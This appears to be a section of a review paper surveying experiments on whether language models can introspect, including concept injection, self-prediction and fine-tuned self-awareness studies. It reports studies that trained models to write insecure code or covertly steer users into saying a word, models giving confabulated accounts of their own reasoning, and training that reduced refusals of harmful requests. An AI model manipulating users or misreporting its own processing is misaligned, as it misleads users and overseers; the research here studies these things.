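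Some existing architectures represent some of their own states. An ACT-R production rule can test whether an attempt to retrieve a fact has failed. When Soar can't choose between several possible actions, it puts a description of the impasse into working memory, including the options that tied. If a system used this description to report "I couldn't decide between these two", the report would be grounded, because the system would have said something else if there had been no tie. But the description leaves out how Soar's rules proposed those two options. A designer could have Soar record that too, but would have to decide again at every further step what was worth recording.

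Designers can add introspective access to either kind of architecture, but they have to choose what the added part receives and what it must produce. Suppose a modeller wants an arithmetic network to report whether it counted or retrieved an answer. A second-order network that receives only the question and the answer cannot distinguish the two methods, since both can give the same answer. If it receives the hidden activity, it can succeed as long as that activity differs between the methods.

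The second-order network also needs correct examples to learn from. If the modeller labels each training problem by examining what the first-order network did, the second-order network can learn to report the method. If the labels come from adults who say they retrieved every small sum, and Uittenhove and colleagues are right that these adults were counting, the second-order network will learn to report retrieval when the first-order network counts, despite having full access to the hidden activity. Researchers who train language models to report on themselves face the same choice of what counts as a correct answer.

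## Language models tested by comparing reports with behaviour

A modeller can examine a small arithmetic network and label each answer as counted or retrieved. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a large language model, so many researchers judge its self-reports against its behaviour. They measure what the model does, ask it about that behaviour in a separate conversation so that it can't reread its answers, and check whether its report is more accurate than an outsider's. Nisbett and Bellows used much the same design when they compared women's explanations of how they had rated a job applicant with observers' guesses.

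The outsider may be the same model before training, a different model, or a simple classifier that receives only the question. If the outsider has little information, a model may beat it just because the model has more information about the subject.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection has to meet two conditions. One is privileged access, where the report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. The other is second-order computation, where the report comes from a representation of the model's own state or process. This second condition is close to Lindsey's metacognitive representation. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of an activation pattern passes a threshold. Its reports could be accurate and grounded, but the rule would not represent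 the state as a state.

### Defining a function learned from examples

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could describe something it had learned only from examples. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on 19 mathematical functions with meaningless names such as "rkadzu". Each training document gave an input and an output, such as 19 and 6 for a function that divides by three and rounds down. No document defined a function, but the model could write a correct definition in code when asked what a function computed. It could also work backwards from outputs to inputs. It was unreliable, though, and failed to learn some functions at all.

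A model might answer "x + 14" because that is a natural guess. The researchers therefore measured how often it gave the same definition when they asked about other names. A model that picked one of the 19 definitions at random would be right one time in 19, and GPT-3.5 did better than that.

The model might also have remembered individual examples and worked out the function only when asked, much as the ACT-R model of the sugar factory relies on earlier trials. To test this, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 training examples into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model without fine-tuning it or letting it reason in writing. This model did worse than the fine-tuned one, which had no examples in its prompt. They concluded that the fine-tuned model had probably learned the functions during training. The comparison isn't decisive, because fine-tuning had used about 5,000 examples relevant to each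 question. But increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 10 to 200 made little difference.

The definition is a kind of self-report, because the model itself calculates "rkadzu". But "divide by three and round down" may describe only its answers. The network could reach them some other way, just as Smolensky's circuit network can obey Ohm's law without storing it as a rule.

### Risky choices and insecure code

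According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour and found that the models could say which tendency they had. The training examples showed the behaviour without describing it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this result with Treutlein's because in both cases a model infers a common pattern from many separate training examples.

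Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of Betley's experiments on models whose weights are public. They trained one model to prefer gambles to smaller guaranteed rewards and another to write code with security flaws. They trained a third to manoeuvre a user into saying a particular word, either "ring" or "spring", without using the word itself. They then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and recorded the share of answers that they classified as self-aware:

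| Trained habit | Fine-tuning in every layer | Minimal fine-tuning in one layer | Steering vector, no weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Eliciting "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Eliciting "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The researchers changed a model's weights by training it on examples, and the model then described in words the habit it had learned. These results challenge a simple reading of the PDP claim that a network can't inspect its weights, which might suggest that it also can't report anything it has learned only through changes to them.

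But the claim rules out only inspection, and the weights can still affect what a network writes through its activity. The minimal fine-tuning shows how little this requires. It leaves a layer's original weights $W$ in place and adds a small correction built from a column of numbers $b$ and a row of numbers $a$. The layer's output for an input $x$ becomes

$$h = Wx + c\,b\,(a \cdot x)$$

where $c$ is a constant. Because $a \cdot x$ is a single number, the correction can push the layer's activity only along the line that $b$ defines. The input determines how far it pushes and which way.

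Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that in many experiments of this kind, fine-tuning essentially adds a constant vector, called a steering vector, to the model's activations, which moves the model towards a general concept. Bozoukov and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly on examples of the habit, without changing any weights. The models described their habits about as well as before. They could not have learned about a new habit by inspecting their weights, because the weights held no trace of it.

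Pushing a model towards the concept of risk could make it choose a gamble and also answer "risk" when asked which it prefers. The report would then be grounded in the state that drives the choice. But the model would not have to represent itself as a risk-taker, just as Lindsey's imagined model does not have to notice that it is thinking about love. Plunkett and colleagues similarly say that Betley's results may mean only that training a model to take risks also trained it to describe itself as risk-seeking.

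Bozoukov and colleagues also compared the steering vectors for risky choices and insecure code in a single model. The vectors pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and each seldom produced the self-description associated with the other. The researchers suggest that models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" for different tasks instead of developing a unified self-awareness. The comparison alone doesn't establish this, because the vectors also encode the habits themselves, so we would expect them to differ even if the model used the same ability to describe both.

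A constant push is a less plausible explanation of Treutlein's 19 functions, because the model had to give a different definition for each name. The new weights probably make each name produce its own activation pattern, and the rest of the network can produce a definition from that pattern without inspecting a weight.

### Predicting one's own answers

Researchers can also ask a model what it would do in a situation and then put it in that situation. Binder and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers. These models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data about it, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. Because the other models had the same data, these results are real evidence of privileged access.

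However, a model could succeed by silently working out the answer it would give. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether, if told to name an animal, it would give a word of more than five letters. The model could compute "elephant", check the word's length and reply "yes". Binder and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, which Singh and colleagues call self-simulation. An outsider can't do the same without running the model, so the result still meets the test of privileged access. But it doesn't show second-order computation, because the model only has to represent its answer, not how it arrived at it. Nisbett and Wilson would say that the model has access to the product of its thinking but not the process.

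Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) used a stricter comparison in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They asked 21 open models about grammar and about which word was likely to come next, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the text, which directly measure what a model has learned about language. If a model has privileged access, its answers should predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model. The researchers found no evidence of this. The models did answer the questions well, which could have been mistaken for self-knowledge without the second model as a comparison.

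Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models without any special training. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks, in which models must answer without written reasoning:

| Task | What the model has to do | Scores of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | Predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of its own answer | 38–60% |
| Ethical dilemmas | Predict which action it would choose after reasoning in writing | 54–70% |
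| Prompt reconstruction | Pick which of five similar questions led to an answer it gave | 36–61% |
| Heads-Up | Work out a secret word from clues written by another copy of itself | 91–99% |

Success at Heads-Up is weak evidence of introspection, since almost any model could find the word from good clues. A model could succeed at word prediction by simulating itself, as it could in Binder's design. The more informative result is that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). Naphade and colleagues describe the outsiders' score in one place as the average of all the other models and in another as the average of the best ones, which would be a more demanding comparison. Either way, the outsiders had not been trained on the model they were predicting, so they had less information about it than Binder's outsiders did. An outsider that had read a thousand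 of GPT-4o's answers might predict its next one better than an outsider that had read none.

The dilemmas seem harder to explain by self-simulation, because the model has to predict a choice it would reach only after writing out its reasoning. Naphade and colleagues estimated the probabilities $p$ with which a model chose each action after such reasoning, the probabilities $p'$ that it predicted, and the probabilities $p^*$ with which it chose when it had to answer at once. They measured how far the other two were from $p$ with a quantity called KL divergence:

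$$\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel p') = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{p'_i}$$

In an invented example, a model chooses the first action 80% of the time after reasoning, predicts that it will do so 70% of the time, and chooses it 50% of the time when answering at once. The divergence from its choices after reasoning is about 0.03 for the prediction and 0.19 for the immediate answer, so the prediction reveals something about those choices that the immediate answer doesn't. Naphade and colleagues found a difference in this direction for GPT-5.2 and took it as definitive proof that models have latent access to what they will do in the long run.

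This claim is too strong, because a model asked what it would decide after careful thought may just consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues found that another model, Qwen3-32B, spread its attention over more of the text when it predicted its choice than when it answered at once, and they conjecture that this led to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the prediction comes from a better attempt at the dilemma rather than from knowledge of the model's own habits. One could test this by asking the model to predict how some other careful reasoner would choose, and checking whether those predictions match the model's own later choices as well as its self-predictions do.

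Naphade and colleagues also looked for a way that models could learn to predict their own behaviour without being trained to do so. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly assigned words. Afterwards, it was better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which the training had not included. But the new prompt referred to the original question, so the model may have produced the word it had learned to associate with that question, whether or not it took the prompt to be about itself.

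### The weights behind Macbeth's choice of condo

Plunkett and colleagues asked models for information they could not get from their answer to a single question. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI models from 2024, to make choices for 100 imaginary agents. Each agent always chose between options of one kind, such as condos for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. The options differed on the same five attributes each time, such as a condo's size and ceiling height. Each agent had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute, and preferred the option with the higher weighted total, as the renters in Morris and colleagues' study would have done under the classical theory of choice. The training data included 50 choices by each agent but not the weights.

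The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each agent and estimated the weights that best explained them. These estimates correlated with the assigned weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned most of what they could from the examples. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making a choice as the agent and to report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. They asked ten times for each agent and averaged the answers.

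| Stage at which the models gave their reports | Correlation with weights in use, GPT-4o | Correlation with weights in use, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row gives the outsider's score. The untrained models had as much information as the trained ones about what people usually like in a condo, but this didn't help, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The trained models couldn't have inferred the weights from choices in the prompt, because it contained none. Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the literature.

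For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained each model on correct reports for 50 agents and asked it to describe the weights of the other 50, so it could not succeed by memorising the answers. The correct reports gave the weights the researchers had originally assigned, not the slightly different ones the models had learned. If they had used the learned weights, the improvement might have come only from models reporting where common sense had pulled them away from the assigned weights.

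The correlations alone don't show that the reports were as detailed as Plunkett and colleagues suggest. Imagine a model that reports every weight as either 100 or −100, and gets the direction right on a proportion $q$ of the attributes. If the weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100 and the errors are unrelated to their size, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\,(2q - 1)$$

which is 0.54 when $q$ is 0.81. A model that knew only whether Macbeth liked or disliked high ceilings, and was wrong about one attribute in five, could therefore have matched GPT-4o's score before the extra training. On the other hand, the researchers could only estimate the weights in use, from 50 choices per agent, and errors in their estimates would make accurate reports look worse.

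A final experiment tested whether training on reports about the original agents would help with 100 new ones, whose preferences the models had never learned from examples. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging for efforts to train models to explain themselves, but the new agents' preferences were not randomly assigned, so the models could report them accurately without introspection. When a model chooses cereal for Jean Valjean, it relies on general ideas about what he would want, and an outsider could use the same ideas to guess how much weight it gives each attribute. The training may also have taught the models how to use the reporting scale from −100 to 100.

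Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models' accurate reports came from introspection. They say that fine-tuning on choices might have given the models a disposition to report the weights without introspecting. Singh and colleagues develop this into a general objection. While learning to choose condos for Macbeth, the models may also have stored the fact that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings. They could then give an accurate report by retrieving that fact, without monitoring the process that produces a choice.

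Mary's friend, too, could recite her number while using a separate rule to dial it. The objection is especially plausible here because the prompt asks the model to imagine being a named character, so a fact about Macbeth would be enough to produce the report. The models also reported without making a choice, as people would in the control that Nisbett and Wilson proposed, so the reports contain no information about how they made any particular decision.

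The privileged access in this study is also limited, at least by Song and colleagues' strict standard. Singh and colleagues point out that an outsider who watches the model make enough choices can estimate its weights, which is how Plunkett and colleagues measured them. The design therefore supports the model having an advantage over an outsider who sees a single conversation, but leaves open whether it has one over an outsider who can test it repeatedly.

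### Labels that the question gives away

Experiments by Singh and colleagues show how easily a study can fail to establish even privileged access. In a 2025 study, Li Ji-An and colleagues gave a model sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", with labels calculated from the model's internal activity. After seeing enough labelled examples, the model could label new sentences correctly, which the researchers took as evidence that it could monitor that activity.

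Some of the labels came from a classifier that Ji-An and colleagues had trained to detect ethical violations from the activity. A model could therefore get them right by judging whether the behaviour in each sentence was wrong. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the classifier. The new classifier still measured a property of the model's activity, but one unrelated to ethics. The accuracy of the Llama models they tested fell almost to what they would have scored by always giving the more common label.

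The control shows that the models didn't need access to their own activity to succeed on the original test. It doesn't prove that they had no access, because an arbitrary measurement may be harder to learn from examples than a meaningful one, and a model could have access to some of its states but not to the one measured.

They found the same weakness in a 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a model had to predict how strongly its activity would favour a true answer such as "Paris" or a false one such as "Rome" when a prompt contradicted what it had learned. The labels divided this strength into three levels, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For the false answer, Llama 3-70B was right 39% of the time. A simple classifier was right 51% of the time, although it was given only the words for the subject and the false answer, such as "France" and "Rome". Much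 of the answer could therefore be predicted from the words alone. The classifier had hundreds of training examples and the model had 30, so the comparison doesn't show which is the better learner.

Singh and colleagues accept that Lindsey's concept injection experiments establish privileged access, because the experimenter changes the model's activity but not the text. They object that a model could pass just by noticing something unusual. So they added trials in which they did not change the activity but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, such as sushi or poetry. They could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, so they ran the experiment on open models.

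When Gemma-3-27B could answer only that a thought had or had not been injected, it never reported an injection on ordinary trials. It reported one on 11% of trials with a real injection and 49% of trials with the obsessive prompt. With one wording of the instructions, Llama-3.1-70B could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. It then classified real injections as injections 40% of the time and as prompt manipulations 38% of the time.

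These results fit a general sensitivity to anything irregular, which Zou and colleagues think need not rule out introspective access. But Llama also answered that nothing had happened on 55% of the trials with the obsessive prompt, even though the manipulation was plainly visible. It may not have understood the question well enough for its answers to reveal much about introspection.

Singh and colleagues don't conclude that the models lack introspection. They also say that distinguishing the two interventions would not show second-order computation, because a model could have learned how each one typically changes its activity. They would consider it stronger evidence to find an internal feature that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that the model also uses for other purposes, such as deciding when to hedge.

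## Language models tested by measuring or changing internal states

When asked to add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, answers 95. When asked how it got there, it says that it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced the calculation inside the network and found a different method. One path estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another computed its exact last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The model then combined the two results.

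This method never carries a digit. If the estimate is 92, for example, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95, and any other estimate between 90 and 100 gives the same answer. The carried 1 in the model's explanation comes from the way schools teach addition, which training text often describes, so the model could have explained someone else's sum the same way.

Most of the network's units respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers couldn't identify this method from the units directly. They trained a transcoder to replace part of the network. Its units, called features, tend to respond to something recognisable, such as numbers ending in 6. The researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and kept the strongest links. They checked these links by suppressing features in the original model to see whether its output changed as predicted.

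A transcoder only approximates the network, so every trace leaves some activity unexplained. The method also treats as given which earlier words the model attends to. The researchers said the method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Zou and colleagues object that features found this way may not exactly match the model's own computation. The trace is therefore better evidence that the two paths exist than that they alone produced the answer.

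### Injecting a thought about bread

A trace can show that a report is wrong. To find out whether a report depends on an internal state, a researcher has to change the state, which Lindsey does by concept injection. To get a pattern for bread, he records the model's activity just before it replies to "Tell me about bread" and subtracts its average activity for other words. He then tells the model that he can inject thoughts into its network and asks whether it detects one. On injection trials, he adds the pattern to the model's activity at one layer:

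$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

Here $h$ is the activity the layer would otherwise have had, $v_{\text{bread}}$ is the pattern and $\alpha$ is its strength. He keeps adding the pattern while the model writes its reply.

A second model judges the replies. To succeed, a reply must be coherent, claim to detect a thought, name the right concept, and make the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes cases in which the model learns about the injection by reading its own output. In one such case, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", then noticed the odd word and changed its answer.

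Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 were the most successful models. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. Anthropic's released models never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. A model with a 3% false-alarm rate would have less than a 5% chance of making no false reports in 100 trials, so 20% is well above what false alarms could explain. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

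The model detected injected concepts best when they were added about two-thirds of the way through the network. In later layers, injection sometimes made the model mention the concept without reporting anything unusual. Weak injections often went undetected, while strong ones overwhelmed the model. When "dust" was injected strongly, for example, the model claimed that there was a speck of dust. Random patterns were harder to detect than concepts, and the model detected only 9 out of 100 even when they were injected at a much greater strength.

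The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept. Even a successful reply may contain confabulation. The experiment can confirm that the model detected something and named it correctly, but not that the thought felt "overly intense", as the model claimed in one reply.

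### Noticing a thought without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At its best layer, Qwen reported detecting a thought in 53.9% of its coherent replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. "Apple" made up 74.8% of the wrong concepts it named.

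Qwen seems to have detected that something was unusual and then guessed a common, concrete word. If it had half-recognised the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "toast" or "flour" for bread. Its wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after 43 words on average with one injection layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting at the end of the question, Qwen detected thoughts about as often as before, but with injections in later layers it mentioned the right concept less often. Some correct answers therefore probably came from the injection making the word more likely while the model was writing.

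Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. The comparison fits the confabulated guesses, but Nisbett and Wilson's participants were unaware of the process, whereas Qwen detected a disturbance in its processing and did not identify the content.

The detection rates include some answers unrelated to introspection. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. With a strong injection at layer 30, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time, and in 16.3% of coherent replies it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer, it said yes more often when asked about its own injected thought than when asked any of these other questions, so a tendency to say yes explains only part of the result.

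### How a disturbance becomes a yes

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They scored each feature by how strongly it pushed the model towards answering "Yes" instead of "No":

$$s_f = a_f\; d_f \cdot (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})$$

where $a_f$ is the feature's activity, $d_f$ is the direction in which it pushes the network's activity, and $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ are the directions that favour each word. The features with the most negative scores, which they call gates, are active when nothing unusual has happened and make the model answer no. An injection activates other features, called evidence carriers, in the layers just after it. These suppress the gates, and the model can then say yes.

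Two interventions support this account. When Macar and colleagues injected a concept but returned the gates to their usual activity, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed gate activity into a model without an injection, its output reported a detected thought up to 25.1% of the time.

Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on the same gates. A gate's activity is therefore a poor guide to whether the injected concept was bread or justice, which may be why models detect injected concepts more often than they can identify them. Identification relies mostly on other features in later layers. When the researchers made the model try to name the concept, returning the gates to normal reduced its success rate only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

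A mechanism like this couldn't correct the model's account of 36 + 59, so a model could detect every injected thought and still say that it carried the 1. The model estimates the answer and finds its last digit through ordinary processing, which leaves no disturbance to detect. To describe this processing, the model would have to represent which paths contributed to the answer and what each one did.

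The gates develop late in training. Before fine-tuning, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues followed another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, through its training and found that fine-tuning on good answers alone wasn't enough for it to tell the two cases apart. It began to do so only after developers trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

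A model that answers no may still have detected the injection, just as the children who didn't mention a shortcut may have known they used it. When Macar and colleagues removed the activity that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training a single added pattern to encourage accurate reports improved detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms.

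### Eight models that noticed nothing

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reached a much more negative conclusion. He gave eight open models ordinary test questions, altered their internal activity on some trials and asked whether their computation had changed. On sham trials he altered nothing. He scored the answers by how well they separated the two kinds of trial:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(g_{\text{altered}} > g_{\text{sham}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, P(g_{\text{altered}} = g_{\text{sham}})$$

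Here $g$ is how strongly an answer indicates a change. A perfect detector scores 1. A model that always gives the same answer, whether yes or no, produces only ties and scores 0.5.

Across more than 78,000 measurements, no model did reliably better than chance. The most precise estimate was 0.5007, from 11,216 pairs of altered and sham trials. But the models' activity did contain information about the alterations, since a linear probe (a simple classifier) that Ferrara trained on it identified altered trials with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75% in Mistral 7B. After he fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to report the alterations, it was right on all 200 new trials.

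Ferrara's conclusion that current open models can't introspect on events of this kind is broader than his evidence supports. The 11,216 pairs all came from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, and the comparison of all eight models used only 508 pairs. The largest model had about 15 billion weights, far fewer than the open models Lederman and Mahowald tested. His interventions had no meaning that a model could name, so the study couldn't test identification.

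Qwen2.5-7B answered no on every trial that Ferrara could score, but it reported less confidence when he had altered its activity. Its confidence ratings separated altered from unaltered trials with an AUROC of 0.647. This looks more like a strong default answer than a complete lack of access, although altering a model's activity could also lower its stated confidence without the model representing the change.

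### Eight models that noticed noise

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, also tested eight open models, with 8 to 36 billion weights. They used disturbances that favour no particular concept. Gaussian noise adds random numbers that average zero. Dropout sets each activity value $x$ to zero with probability $p$ and scales up the values that remain, so that the average stays the same:

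$$p \cdot 0 + (1-p)\cdot \frac{x}{1-p} = x$$

The researchers disturbed a model's activity for one of two sentences and asked the model which one. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right at least about 80% of the time, and most were always right. To check whether the models simply picked the disturbed sentence whatever the question, the researchers also asked easy questions about the sentences, such as which one was about animals. The disturbed sentence was the right answer only half the time, yet the models stayed above 95% accuracy over a range of strengths at which they could also locate the disturbance.

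When given only one sentence, most models answered yes more often as the disturbance grew stronger. Without a disturbance, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. Three models did noticeably worse on this test, including OLMo 3.1 32B, which could locate a disturbance very accurately but rarely reported one.

Two Qwen models showed some ability to tell noise from dropout without any examples. Qwen3-32B tended to answer "dropout" whatever the researchers had done. When the labels were "masking" and "jitter", it had no such preference and correctly identified noise up to 86.7% of the time. None of 50 unrelated label pairs, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern. The model therefore seems to connect a change in its activity with the meaning of a word for that change, not just detect an anomaly. Fornasiere and colleagues could not explain how it does this, and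 the other six models did not show the same ability.

### Why the results differ

| | Ferrara | Fornasiere and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the main tests changed activity | One layer, the 16th | Every layer, for each word of a sentence |
| Question | Did your computation change? | Which sentence did we disturb? Did we disturb this one? |
| Size of models | 0.5 to 15 billion weights | 8 to 36 billion weights |
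| Result | Chance | Near-perfect choice between sentences; weaker on yes or no |

Both studies tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and their results for it agree better than their titles suggest. When Ferrara asked the model whether anything had changed, it did no better than chance. In Fornasiere and colleagues' experiments, it could identify which of two sentences they had disturbed, but it was one of the three models that did worse when given a single sentence. A model choosing between two sentences can compare them and does not have to decide whether to say yes.

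Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that the layer where a model's activity is changed strongly affects how well the model can locate the change. They had OLMo 3 32B read nine numbered sentences, added a pattern to its activity for one of them and asked which one they had altered. At the same relative strength, the model was right 89.6% of the time when they added the pattern at layer 0, the first layer, and 37.7% when they added it at layer 6. Guessing would give 11.1%. Ferrara tested layers from 8 to 31 and might have found more at the very beginning of the network, although his smaller models might have failed there too.

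Rubin and colleagues also trained a probe to find the altered sentence and compared it with the model's own answers at different stages of training:

| Stage of training (injection at layer 0) | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 37.2% | Not compared |
| After 8.4 billion words and word parts | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

A probe can read a state almost perfectly even when the model can't report it at all, as in Ferrara's experiment. Even a network with random weights carries a trace of the change to later words. The probe learned from 288 correct examples and the model had none, so the comparison is uneven. The researchers also chose layer 0 after looking at many settings, and the added pattern was four times the size of the model's typical activity, so the 89.6% figure reflects favourable conditions.

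If the location of a change to a model's internal states is easy to recover, the model may be able to report it correctly without having any broader ability to inspect its own computation.

Zou and colleagues identified one way a model can have information without reporting it. They injected concepts at one of ten positions in a text, or at none, and asked three smaller models for the position. A small group of the network's components, which they call gate heads, influenced whether a model reported any position. One or two components in a later layer, called router heads, helped select which position it named.

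In one test, researchers combined the gate heads' activity from a trial with an injection at one position and the router heads' activity from a trial with an injection at another. The model usually named the position from the router heads' trial. When the researchers returned the gate heads to normal, the model tended to answer "none" even if the router heads still carried the position, so its answer left out information it would otherwise have used.

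The models' accuracy also depended on details that have nothing to do with introspection. When nothing had been changed, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" on 97% of trials if the positions were labelled with letters in alphabetical order, but on only 13% if they were labelled with digits in random order. Random patterns failed in Zou and colleagues' experiment, whereas Rubin and colleagues used them alongside concepts and still found high accuracy. A score from one of these experiments therefore may not carry over to a different disturbance, layer or question.

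### Moving a preference to where it can be reported

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied how a model reports preferences it uses to make choices, rather than how it reports artificial states like injected concepts and noise. They repeated Plunkett's experiment on choosing for imaginary characters and followed Qwen3-32B as it learned.

| Stage of training | Correlation of choices with the intended preferences | Correlation of reports with the model's own choices |
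|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could report why, an ability the researchers never trained. Karmiloff-Smith expected this order in children, whereas ACT* has the reverse. Smaller Qwen models also learned to choose well but never reported accurately, and some reported preferences that tended to be the opposite of those they used.

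Atkinson and colleagues removed the newly learned weights one layer after another to find out what had changed. In the later version of the model, the learned preferences depended on layers about five or six places earlier than in the first version. This may matter because activity passes from earlier layers to later ones. If the components that produce a report are in the middle of the network, they can't use a preference that first appears near the end.

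The researchers tested this idea on Qwen3-14B, which couldn't report its preferences accurately after they trained all 40 layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports were much more accurate. This is stronger evidence than the shift they observed in the larger model, because here they changed where the model could store its preferences.

They then asked whether choices and reports relied on the same parts of the network. For 32 new characters, they trained one model that reported accurately and one that didn't, and gave each learned component a score for its importance to choosing and another for its importance to reporting. They compared the two lists of scores, $c$ and $r$, by their cosine similarity:

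$$\cos(c, r) = \frac{c \cdot r}{\lVert c \rVert\, \lVert r \rVert}$$

This measure is 1 if the scores are in the same proportions and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate reporters, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the others, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49, which comes too late for the components at layer 38 to use its output.

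This partly answers Singh and colleagues' objection that a model might choose through one process and report a separately stored fact about the character, because choosing and reporting seem to share some processing in the accurate models. But with a similarity of only 0.34, the two could still differ considerably. All the accurate models also started from the later version of Qwen3-32B and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier version, so the measure may partly reflect how long the starting model had trained. It would be better to test whether the measure can identify inaccurate reporters produced in a different way.

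### Training a model to explain itself

Researchers can also train models to report directly on their internal states. Rivera and Africa (2026), whose results Macar and colleagues summarise, fine-tuned models to detect injected patterns. On concepts left out of the training, their best results were 95.5% for detection and 71.2% for identification, with no false alarms. The training also made models less likely to refuse harmful requests, so improving reports this way may make models less safe.

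Detecting an injection is relatively easy to teach because the researchers know the right answer. For ordinary processing, they first have to work out what the model did. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li and colleagues used interpretability methods to get these answers, then trained models to describe what a feature represents, how changing internal activity affects the output, and which parts of the input influenced an answer. Models generally explained themselves better than other models explained them, which suggests some privileged access. But a model trained this way will also learn any mistakes the interpretability method makes.

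Suppose researchers use the addition trace to train Claude to say "I estimated the size of the answer and worked out the last digit separately". If Claude solves every sum in the training examples this way, it could learn to repeat the sentence regardless of how it solved the sum. The training would also need sums that Claude solves differently, such as 2 + 2, which it may remember. The researchers could then suppress the path that estimates size and see whether Claude stops mentioning the estimate. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* supports this approach, because training on deliberate changes to internal signals made reports depend more on those signals.

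### What can reach a model's words

According to Zou and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) have characterised which of a model's representations it can put into words. In ACT*, these would be the contents of working memory, and in Smolensky's account they would be large, stable patterns of activity. Both descriptions fit language models only loosely.

In Atkinson and colleagues' models that report accurately, a preference at layer 38 seems to be available for both choosing and reporting, much as several production rules in ACT* can use the same fact. But a layer isn't a separate store like working memory, and a component can use a preference only if the preference appears earlier in the network than the component does.

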